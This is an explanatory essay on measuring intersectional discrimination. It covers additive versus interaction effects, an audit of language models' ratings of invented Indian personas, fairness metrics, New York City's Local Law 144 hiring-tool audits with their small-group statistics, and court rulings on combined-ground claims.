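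*On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) criticizes loose definitions but uses this reasoning too when it illustrates non-additive discrimination with a study of job applications. Employers invited women with Turkish names to interviews less often than women with German names, and women with Turkish names and headscarves less often still. As described, the results do not cover women with German names who wear headscarves. Without that group, nobody can calculate D, and a penalty for the name plus a penalty for the headscarf would explain the pattern as well as an interaction would.

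### Measuring the distance from the sum

Rahul and colleagues propose a test called the Additive Intersectional Screen, or Addis. They designed it for an audit in which language models rated 10,000 fictional people, or personas, with six identity attributes. It works as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts each persona's ratings by adding one effect per attribute: ŷ = c + β(gender) + β(age) + β(orientation) + β(class) + β(religion) + β(caste).
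2. Subtract the prediction from the actual ratings, y. What remains is the residual, y − ŷ.
3. Average the residuals of everyone in a combined group, such as Muslim women. The length of this average, δ, is the additive residual distance.
4. Create 2,000 artificial datasets in which the effects only add. Each keeps every persona's prediction but flips the sign of the residual at random. Fit the regression again each time and recalculate δ for every group.
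5. Adjust each δ for the size of the group, since small groups stray further by chance. Flag a group if its adjusted distance beats the largest one found anywhere in at least 95% of the artificial datasets.

The sign flips in step 4 remove interactions without changing the separate effects. If a model rates all Muslim women 1.5 points higher than the sum of the separate effects predicts, their residuals are all positive. After the flips, about half are negative and the average is close to zero. Step 5 uses the largest distance because the audit tests 738 combined groups. At the usual 5% error rate, separate tests would flag about 37 of them by chance.

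The regression includes all six attributes even though each combined group involves only two. A group might happen to contain more poor personas than usual, and the effect of poverty would then look like an interaction in a regression on gender and religion alone.

With one outcome and four equally large groups, δ is the absolute value of D divided by four. In the fairness gerrymandering example from the first section, where the classifier selected only young women and old men, D is −200 points, so δ is 50 points, which matches the error in each of the four cells.

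### A benchmark with known answers

To compare the tests, Rahul and colleagues needed data in which they knew which groups interacted. They took real ratings by three language models and removed any interactions, but kept each attribute's separate effect and the individual variation. They then planted interactions of known size in some copies of the data. The table gives results from 150 datasets without planted interactions, and the share of planted interactions that each test found.

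| Test | Comparison data | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | Identity labels shuffled | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% |
| Usual rule | Separate effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% |
| Addis | Separate effects kept | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% |

Almost all of the false flags came from the shuffled comparison. With comparison data that kept the separate effects, the usual rule rarely raised a false flag, but this repaired rule still found only a third of the planted interactions. It misses many because it measures distance from the population average, and an interaction may barely change that distance. Rahul and colleagues planted an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations in the same group in two different directions. When it pointed the same way as the sum of the separate effects, the repaired rule found it 43% of the time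 and Addis 38%. When it pointed at right angles to the sum, the repaired rule never found it and Addis found it 53% of the time.

The 84% probably overstates Addis's sensitivity, because the planted interactions copied groups that Addis had already flagged in real ratings. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a fair contest. In a harder version, they picked five groups at random and rounded the ratings to whole numbers. With interactions of the same size as before, Addis detected 29.5% and the repaired rule 5.2%. With interactions twice as large, Addis detected 78.1% and the repaired rule 69.2%, but about 98% of the groups the rule flagged were correct, compared with 72% for Addis. Addis is still more sensitive, but an auditor who mainly wants to avoid false alarms could reasonably use the repaired rule for large interactions.

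### Thirteen models and 10,000 invented Indians

In the audit, each persona appeared in a short scene, such as a queue at a ferry landing, and the scene mentioned all six attributes. The models rated how well each of 82 questionnaire statements described the persona, and Rahul and colleagues combined these ratings into scores for nine traits. They assigned most attributes independently, which makes the separate effects easier to estimate but means the personas do not mirror India's population.

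The tests covered 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. The usual rule, with shuffled labels, flagged an average of 52 of the 738 combined groups per model, or 7.1%. Addis flagged 22, or 3.0%. Only about nine groups per model were flagged by both, so most of the groups the usual rule flagged could be two separate effects adding up. The usual rule also missed more than half of the groups Addis flagged.

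Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the most flagged interactions in every model. With the main prompt wording, models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted and less anxious than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict. The typical difference in anxiety was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21. When Rahul and colleagues reworded the prompts, the two identities still interacted in most models, but the drop in anxiety weakened or disappeared. Auditors who use a single wording could therefore wrongly conclude that two identities compound or cancel each other's effects.

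A single flag can be unreliable for other reasons too. When Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit of five models with new personas, only about half of the flagged groups were flagged again. An unusual group also distorts the predictions for groups that share an attribute with it. Addis had flagged queer men in 12 models, but they remained significant in only 4 after the regression accounted for the unusual ratings of queer transgender people.

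Some groups were too small to test in this way, so Rahul and colleagues also took individual personas and changed only two labels. They switched Brahmin, the highest caste group, to Dalit, the lowest, and rich to poor working class, separately and together. In 12 of the 13 models, the interaction was larger than for a pair of minor changes in age and class, which they used for comparison. The main audit had found no consistent interactions for caste, which shows that a large audit can miss an effect in small groups.

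### Rounding can create an interaction

The models' ratings were whole numbers, and rounding can make additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 3.1 and each of two identities raises it by 0.3. People with one of the identities then have an underlying rating of 3.4, and people with both have 3.7. After rounding, having one identity makes no difference to the rating of 3, while having both raises it to 4.

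In the benchmark with rounded answers, Addis wrongly flagged at least one group in 20% of datasets, although it aims for 5%. The figure rises to 40% if it includes groups where rounding alone had created an interaction large enough to detect. The other published tests that Rahul and colleagues tried did worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets. When they kept the rounded noise but made the underlying averages exactly additive, Addis raised false flags in 4.7% of datasets. The test therefore works on whole numbers, and the extra flags reflect interactions that exist in the rounded answers.

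Rounding probably explains only a few of the flags in the audit. The benchmark datasets averaged about three groups with a detectable rounding interaction, whereas Addis flagged 55 per model when it used the 82 answers directly.

### An interaction in differences but not in ratios

Rounding is one change of scale among many. Suppose a classifier selects 40% of young men, 20% of young women, 20% of older men and 10% of older women. In differences, being a woman costs young applicants 20 points and older applicants 10, so D = 10 − 20 − 20 + 40 = +10 points. In ratios, being a woman halves the chance of selection at any age, and being older halves it for either gender. The ratio version of D is

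[r(old women) × r(young men)] / [r(old men) × r(young women)] = (10 × 40) / (20 × 20) = 1,

which means no interaction.

Other reasonable scales give different answers. The table shows the selection rate each scale predicts for older women if there is no interaction. Odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection, and many regressions for yes-or-no decisions use them.

| Scale | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
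|---|---|---|
| Differences in selection rate | 0% | 10% |
| Ratios of selection rates | 10% | 10% |
| Ratios of odds | 8.6% | 10% |
| Ratios of rejection rates | Below 0% | 10% |

The last row arises because the classifier rejects 60% of young men and 80% of each of the other two groups, young women and older men, so multiplying the increases gives a predicted rejection rate of 107% for older women. Measured in ratios, the same decisions therefore show no interaction if the auditor counts selections and a large one if the auditor counts rejections.

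VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two factors both affect an outcome, there must be an interaction in differences, in ratios or in both. So finding an interaction on some scale shows little more than that both factors matter. The interaction can also be positive on one scale and negative on the other. In one set of data on lung cancer, the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos and 4.5% for people exposed to both. The combined risk is 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts, but only 78% of what multiplying them predicts.

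VanderWeele and Knol recommend always checking differences, because differences show how many people a treatment would help. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in people without a certain gene and from 4% to 10% in people with it. The drug multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, but treating 100 people would cure three more of them if they lack the gene and six more if they have it.

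That argument carries over only partly to fairness. In the selection example, removing the age penalty would raise the rate from 20% to 40% for older men and from 10% to 20% for older women. For every 100 applicants in each group, older men would gain 20 places and older women 10. Maximising the number of people helped would therefore mean starting with older men, although older women have the lowest rate.

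### Measures of the gap ignore its source

Most measures of fairness for combined groups make no comparison with a sum. Subgroup fairness, which Kearns and colleagues proposed, sets a limit γ for every group g:

|P(selected) − P(selected | g)| × P(g) ≤ γ.

The first part is the difference between the overall selection rate and the group's own, and P(g) is the group's share of the population. Differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues proposed, sets a limit ε on ratios:

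e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε,

for every pair of combined groups and every outcome y. An ε of zero means identical rates. The formula extends a US guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of discrimination. A ratio of exactly 80% corresponds to an ε of 0.22. Because differential fairness also covers rejections, it can be much stricter. Selection rates of 90% and 80% satisfy the guideline, but one group's rejection rate is twice the other's, which makes ε 0.69.

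Foulds and colleagues illustrate their objection to the weight P(g) with a classifier that selects 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority shrinks from half the population to 1%, the required γ falls from 0.175 to about 0.007, while the required ε stays at 2.08.

Differential fairness for combined groups also protects marginal groups. The selection rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for younger and older women, so it must lie between them. Protecting marginal groups does not guarantee protection for combined groups, as fairness gerrymandering shows.

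Neither formula contains D. The table compares three classifiers, again with four groups of equal size. The last two columns give the smallest limits each classifier meets, counting both marginal and combined groups for γ.

| Pattern | Young men | Young women | Older men | Older women | D | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two added penalties | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0.41 | 0.025 |
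| Only older women penalised | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 | 0.41 | 0.038 |
| Penalties that cancel | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | +40 | 0.41 | 0.025 |

All three have the same ε, and two have the same γ, even though their interactions range from −20 to +40 points. Foulds and colleagues introduce intersectionality as harm that exceeds the sum of its parts, but their measure does not show whether the harm exceeds that sum.

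Kanubala and Valera tested this by simulation. They generated five sets of 10,000 loan applicants, with gender and race each split about evenly. In their notation, discrimination changes an applicant's chances through the term

ν(gender) × G + ν(race) × R + ν(both) × G × R,

where G is 1 for women and 0 for men, and R is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. Education and income also depended on gender and race in some datasets. They set the three coefficients as follows:

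| Dataset | Gender | Race | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Additive plus interaction | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera applied subgroup fairness and three measures based on ratios of approval rates. All four scored higher on the additive data than on the interaction-only data, and highest when both kinds of discrimination were present. They conclude that the measures respond more to additive discrimination than to interactions, and may underestimate harm that arises only in a combined group.

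The ranking is hard to interpret because it depends on how much discrimination of each kind the simulation contains. The coefficients total 1.75 for Black women in the additive data and 2.00 in the interaction-only data, but further coefficients control the effects on education and income, so the additive data may have had larger gaps. Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each measure so that its lowest score across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. A score near zero for the unbiased data therefore shows only that few or no datasets scored lower.

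The interaction-only data also do not fit the paper's definition, which requires that neither gender nor race have an effect when averaged over the other attribute. If the classifier penalises only Black women, women as a whole do worse than men, and Black people do worse than white people. With four groups of equal size, both differences disappear only if Black women do exactly as well as white men, and white women exactly as well as Black men, as in the last row of the earlier table of patterns. The definition therefore excludes a classifier that penalises only Black women, which seems to be the case it was meant for.

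Another of their experiments supports the main criticism better. When they increased either kind of discrimination on its own, all four measures rose steadily. A high score shows that some group does badly, but not whether the cause is separate effects or an interaction.

### What a fairness measure should capture

The disagreement partly reflects two readings of intersectionality. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) distinguishes an additive model, in which disadvantages add up, from an interactive one, in which they combine to produce something more than their sum. It describes most AI work as closer to the additive model.

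In practice, isolating the interaction matters mainly because it affects which remedy will work. Suppose a developer takes the classifiers in the table of three patterns and raises the selection rate by 10 points for women and by 10 points for older people. If the two penalties add up, this brings all four groups to 60%. If the classifier penalised only older women, the same change would leave young men and older women at 60% and raise young women and older men to 70%. Both marginal gaps would be zero, so an auditor who checked gender and age separately would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. Holman and Walker (2020) argue similarly in *Understanding unequal ageing* that, where effects interact, public policies that address one kind of discrimination at a time may not fully help people who face several.

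Leaving out the interaction can also hide who is being harmed. Holman and Walker describe a study of referrals for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure for examining the heart. The researchers modelled sex and race only as separate effects, and concluded that doctors referred women less often than men and Black patients less often than white patients. When other researchers included the interaction, Black women were the only group with lower odds of referral.

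Kanubala and Valera add a legal reason. Someone who suffers two separate kinds of discrimination can complain about each, but many laws offer little help to someone harmed only by the combination. The harm may also differ in kind as well as in amount. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) argues that Black women experience racism differently from Black men and sexism differently from white women, so researchers cannot simply apply a method designed for sexism to a combined group.

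An older woman is no worse off when the classifier penalises only older women than when separate penalties for age and gender add up. In each of the first two rows of the table, 40% of older women get a loan, and those the bank rejects have lost the same thing. Foulds and colleagues defend measures that count the whole gap, arguing that groups with similar potential should usually have similar outcomes. On this view, it does not matter whether the gap is the sum of two effects.

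A measure that counted only the interaction would also miss much of the inequality. Holman and Walker report that health often differs greatly between, for example, a working-class Black woman of 55 and a middle-class white man of 25, and that these gaps come mostly from separate effects adding up. In the example with selection rates of 40%, 20%, 20% and 10%, such a measure would even show an advantage for older women, the group selected least often. This is because, on the scale of differences, the separate effects add up to a predicted rate of 0% for older women, and their actual rate is 10%.

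Crenshaw's account covers both kinds of harm and does not require choosing between them. The case is stronger for using the gap to measure unfairness, because it does not vanish when two penalties simply add up. The interaction is more useful for diagnosis, provided the auditor names the scale and publishes the four rates so that others can check the result on a different scale.

Many scholars of intersectionality would object that this exchange misses the point, because the theory is about social structure, not regression. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, distinguish what people are exposed to from its effect on a measured outcome. Black women may face a kind of discrimination that nobody else does, and it may or may not produce a statistical interaction in, for example, their blood sugar,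 so failing to find one doesn't settle whether the experience exists. Evans and colleagues see intersectionality as a way of framing questions more than as a testable theory, and warn against reducing it to estimating interactions. *Intersectionality in quantitative research* (2021), a systematic review, notes a similar worry that the idea may lose its focus on power and its roots in Black feminist thought as it spreads across disciplines.

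In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on fairness in AI and found that most treated intersectionality as a matter of improving fairness scores for subgroups. Few discussed the social context, and those that mentioned power mostly meant power within the process of building AI. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup fairness, but they want researchers to examine where the inequality comes from, who chooses the data and the definition of fairness, and whether people harmed by a system have a say in its design.

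Neither D nor ε can show why the bank approves 40% of older women. The effects of gender and age on its approval rates might add up because loan officers apply two separate prejudices, or because a lifetime of lower pay and unpaid care has left older women with lower incomes. Changing the classifier could equalise approvals in both cases, but in the second it would not change the women's incomes or their ability to repay.

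## What an audit of combined groups can show: New York City's hiring rule

New York City requires employers who screen applicants with software to publish how often the software selects people of each sex, each race, and each combination of the two. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes this rule, Local Law 144, as the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law is also rare in requiring checks of combined groups. But the audits don't cover age, so even a correct audit can miss discrimination against older women. Many of the combined groups are also too small for the published figures to show whether a tool is fair.

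### How auditors compute the ratios

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) calls for a test of disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes whether or not anyone intended them. It covers the categories that employers report to the federal government on a form called EEO-1. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculation in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Every year, an independent auditor has to:

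1. Calculate the selection rate for each category.
2. Divide it by the rate of the most selected category. The result is the impact ratio.
3. Do this separately for the two sexes, for seven categories of race or ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations.
4. State how many people the calculations omit because their sex or race is unknown.

The rule's worked example uses a hypothetical tool that chooses whom to interview. The table shows how many people the tool selected in each combined group.

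| Race or ethnicity | Men selected | Impact ratio | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 215 of 412 | 1.00 | 197 of 385 | 0.98 |
| Asian | 167 of 321 | 1.00 | 135 of 295 | 0.88 |
| Black | 95 of 226 | 0.81 | 75 of 164 | 0.88 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 90 of 205 | 0.84 | 82 of 190 | 0.83 |
| Two or more races | 52 of 115 | 0.87 | 44 of 98 | 0.86 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 37 of 87 | 0.81 | 15 of 32 | 0.90 |
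| Native American or Alaska Native | 11 of 24 | 0.88 | 7 of 17 | 0.79 |

Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98, and no race or ethnicity has one below 0.84. Under the federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination. Only Native American women fall below 0.8, and if one more of these 17 women had been interviewed, their ratio would be 0.90.

The example also contains a mistake. The rule's separate table for race gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, although the rates for Hispanic men and women are 44% and 43%. Adding the two groups gives 172 selected out of 395 Hispanic applicants, so their impact ratio should be 0.84 instead of the printed 0.97.

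An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example the cut-off is 51 people, so the auditor could omit Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women. The employer must still publish each omitted group's size and selection rate, and the auditor's reason for excluding it.

However, a group's percentage of the data doesn't reliably show whether it is too small to measure. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so a group of four makes up 2.4% of the data and the auditor has to include it. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 19,000, or 1.9%.

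The second example is a tool that scores applicants. For such tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are all men. The impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

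Impact ratios also don't adjust for merit. The bank in the first section, which treated creditworthy women and men alike, would have a ratio of only 0.67.

The audit has no passing or failing ratio. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a published ratio could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

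### Older women in a correct audit

The rule requires audits to cover sex and race or ethnicity, but not age, disability or religion. The invented audit below shows what can be missed.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 416 of 800 (52%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 456 of 1,000 (45.6%) |
| Men selected | 368 of 800 (46%) | 88 of 200 (44%) | 456 of 1,000 (45.6%) |

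If the pattern is the same for every race, every impact ratio the rule requires is 1.00, even though the tool selects older women at 0.38 times the rate of younger women. Adding age as a separate category would give older applicants a ratio of 0.65. That would show that older applicants are at a disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage falls almost entirely on women.

The rule sets a minimum, so an auditor can add age, alone and combined with other attributes. This requires applicants' actual ages, because DCWP does not allow audits to use demographic data guessed by software. But many employers have good reason not to ask applicants how old they are.

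Pooling can hide discrimination even for the categories that the rule covers. Employers may share an audit if each has contributed data, and DCWP does not require them to have used the tool for the same kind of job. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one employer, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. The impact ratio is 0.67 at each employer but 1.00 in their joint audit. This may already happen in practice. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

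### Enforcement up to late 2026

Few employers seem to have published audits at first. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search that found 14 audit reports among 267 employers. Most of the tools in those reports met the 0.8 guideline, but the researchers reasoned that employers were withholding unfavourable results because publishing them could lead to lawsuits. If so, the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

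The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. When the staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP.

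Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to look for violations that no one has complained about. This refusal matters for combined groups because rejected applicants rarely know how the tool treated other people like them.

DCWP may since have become stricter. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among DCWP's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The audit categories appear not to have changed. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend the audit rule.

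### How little 100 applicants can show

Suppose a tool selects 20 of the 100 applicants in a combined group, and the most selected group has a rate of 25%. The impact ratio is 0.8, exactly at the guideline. The standard error of a selection rate p among n people is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the group's underlying rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Dividing by 25% gives an impact ratio between about 0.5 and 1.1. The tool might be selecting this group half as often as the best-treated group, or slightly more often.

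That calculation treats the 25% as exact. If the group with the highest selection rate also has only 100 applicants, the range widens to roughly 0.5 to 1.3. Even if the 25% were exact, the smaller group would need about 1,000 applicants to narrow the range to between 0.7 and 0.9.

Comparing every group with the most selected one makes matters worse, because that group's high rate is often partly due to luck. Suppose all 14 combined groups have 100 applicants and the tool gives everybody the same 20% chance of selection. On average, the highest selection rate will be about 27% and the lowest about 13%, so the lowest impact ratio will be around 0.5 even though the tool treats every group alike. With 10,000 applicants per group, it would be around 0.93.

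Testing for an interaction takes even more data because the calculation combines four uncertain rates. In the city's first example, Black women's selection rate is 4.7 percentage points higher than expected from the separate effects of race and sex. The standard error of that difference is 6.2 points, even though the four groups contain 1,187 people.

DCWP sets no standard for statistical significance. But employers have to publish every group's size and rate, so readers can calculate these ranges themselves.

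### The dilemma of small groups

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how quickly groups shrink as an audit covers more attributes. Three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 combined groups, even without age.

If an audit takes each group's measured rate at face value, the results for small groups are meaningless, since a classifier's accuracy on a group of one can only be 0% or 100%. But if the audit relaxes its standard for small groups, their members get the least protection, even though they may need it most.

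They propose three requirements for any measure of fairness:

- The standard must not be lower for some groups than for others.
- The measure must apply one idea of fairness consistently, without exempting a few people.
- It must not reward a developer for collecting less data or for knowingly making wrong predictions.

Weighting each gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues do, fails the first requirement because, as Foulds and colleagues pointed out, it allows larger gaps for smaller groups. It can also fail the third. Suppose a classifier is right for 85% of people overall but only 15% of a small group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer then collects more data about the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, so the classifier looks less fair even though neither accuracy has changed.

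Himmelreich and colleagues suggest two tests that set the same minimum standard for every group. The optimist presumes that a classifier is fair until the data prove otherwise, and the pessimist presumes the opposite. For a group of n people and a measured accuracy of m, the two tests use the upper and lower ends of the range

m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m) / n).

A classifier's score is the lowest such value among the groups. The table shows the values for a group with a measured accuracy of 80%.

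| People in the group | Optimist's value | Pessimist's value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 78% |

Knowing little about a group can help an employer pass the optimist's test, while a good classifier can fail the pessimist's test because one group is small. In the hiring example, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.5 to 1.1, so the tool would pass the optimist's test and fail the pessimist's.

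Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing shares of 18 benchmark datasets to see whether the optimist's test discourages data collection in practice. The optimist's score generally rose, which is reassuring, but the models were also improving as they learned from more data. An employer who gathers more data to audit a finished tool does not get that improvement.

The formula also fails for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the classifier classifies that person correctly, m is 100% and the range has no width, so even the pessimist's value is 100%. An exact calculation would give 5%. Himmelreich and colleagues offer the tests as illustrations and say the tests still need a correction for testing many groups at once.

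Another remedy is to borrow strength, which means using data about other groups to make a small group's estimate more stable. Suppose a tool selects 4 of 20 older women (20%), while the separate effects of age and sex predict a rate of 40%. A statistical model might give the group's own rate a weight of n / (n + 80), where n is the group's size, and give the prediction the rest. With 20 women, the weight is one fifth, so the estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36%. If the tool had selected 20% of 320 older women, the weight would be four fifths and the estimate would be 24%.

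Such estimates are usually closer to the truth on average, but they understate the kind of harm that an audit of combined groups is meant to find. If the tool penalises only older women, the estimate will leave out most of the penalty until the data include many older women. Himmelreich and colleagues object instead that such models do not allow the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. That objection seems less serious, since these models also produce ranges, although the ranges depend on assumptions about how alike the groups are.

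The remaining options are to collect data for longer or to merge groups. An employer who waits several years for enough applicants may keep using a harmful tool for those years. Merging Native American and Pacific Islander women would give a larger group, but could average the results of a badly treated group with those of a well treated one.

### The summary can decide the winner

An employer choosing between tools has to summarize their selection rates in some way, even if it knows the exact rate for every group. In this invented example, each tool has a selection rate for each of four combined groups.

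| Tool | Selection rates | Lowest rate | Largest gap between two groups | Average gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 60%, 60%, 40% | 40% | 20 points | 10.0 points |
| B | 54%, 54%, 38%, 38% | 38% | 16 points | 10.7 points |
| C | 70%, 65%, 50%, 45% | 45% | 25 points | 15.0 points |

Tool C is best for the worst-off group, B has the smallest maximum gap, and A has the smallest average gap. B's lowest impact ratio is also the highest of the three, at 0.70 compared with 0.67 for A and 0.64 for C. Which tool is fairest therefore depends on the summary measure chosen.

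Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, call such a summary a meta-metric and find that most research uses the worst disparity by default. They compare four patterns of rates that all run from 10% to 90%. In one, three groups have the same rate and the fourth is far from it, while in another the rates are evenly spaced. The largest gap is 80 points in every pattern, so the worst disparity is the same for all four. Other summaries give the patterns different values and rank them in different orders.

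The same thing happened with real data. Monnier and colleagues trained seven models on the Adult income data and compared true positive rates across ten combinations of sex and race. Each model was the fairest on at least one summary. One, a support vector machine, had the smallest maximum gap but came last when they counted how many pairs of groups differed by more than 20 or 30 points. Some of these groups contain very few high earners, so noise in their rates probably contributed to the reversals.

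The summaries also tend to disagree more when there are more groups. In 1,000 sets of random rates, the rank correlations between summaries ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. New York's rule has 14 combined groups.

Monnier and colleagues advise choosing how to summarize the gaps between groups according to which pattern would do the most harm. They suggest counting only the large gaps when the danger is that one group is wrongly imprisoned far more often than others, and adding up all the gaps when the concern is widespread income inequality. The New York rule requires publishing every ratio rather than a single summary, but anyone who quotes only the lowest ratio has chosen a summary.

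### Whether the law recognises the group

An audit that finds harm to a combined group helps its members in court only if they can sue as that group. Five Black women tried to in DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, the 1976 case at the centre of Crenshaw's argument about race and sex. General Motors had not hired Black women before 1964. When it later laid off its newest workers first, all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs.

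The federal district court in Missouri allowed claims of race or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed because the company had hired women, who were white, well before 1964. The court dismissed the race claim and suggested the women join another race discrimination case against the company. It feared that new protected classes would multiply, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

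Other American courts have since accepted combined claims. In Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association (1980), a federal appeals court held that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. In Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming (2020), another appeals court allowed women over 40 to claim discrimination based on sex plus age. New York's audits provide no figures for this kind of claim.

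European Union law has been slower to recognise discrimination on combined grounds. In Parris v Trinity College Dublin (2016), a gay lecturer challenged a pension scheme that paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until he was over 60. The EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation separately, and held that combining the two could not create a new category of discrimination.

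The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, recognises discrimination based on a combination of sex and other protected grounds, including age. However, it covers only pay, and it states that this does not oblige employers to gather data on grounds other than sex. An older woman can therefore claim pay discrimination based on her sex and age together, even though her employer need not collect the data that would reveal it.

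### What an exact claim has to name

The statement "The tool passed its bias audit" leaves out almost everything someone would need to judge it. The table gives the missing details for the city's first example.

| Detail | The city's first example |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Sex and race or ethnicity, but not age |
| Combinations | All 14, three of them small enough to leave out of the impact ratios |
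| Measure | Selection rate, regardless of merit |
| Summary | Lowest impact ratio: 0.79, or 0.81 without the three small groups |
| Group sizes | From 17 Native American women to 412 white men |
| Uncertainty | 95% range of 0.44 to 1.40 for Native American women, and 0.67 to 0.96 for Black men |

With these results, an employer could accurately claim that the tool selected each of the 11 larger groups at no less than 0.81 times the rate for white men. The results don't show that the underlying ratios all exceed 0.8, or that the tool treats older women fairly.
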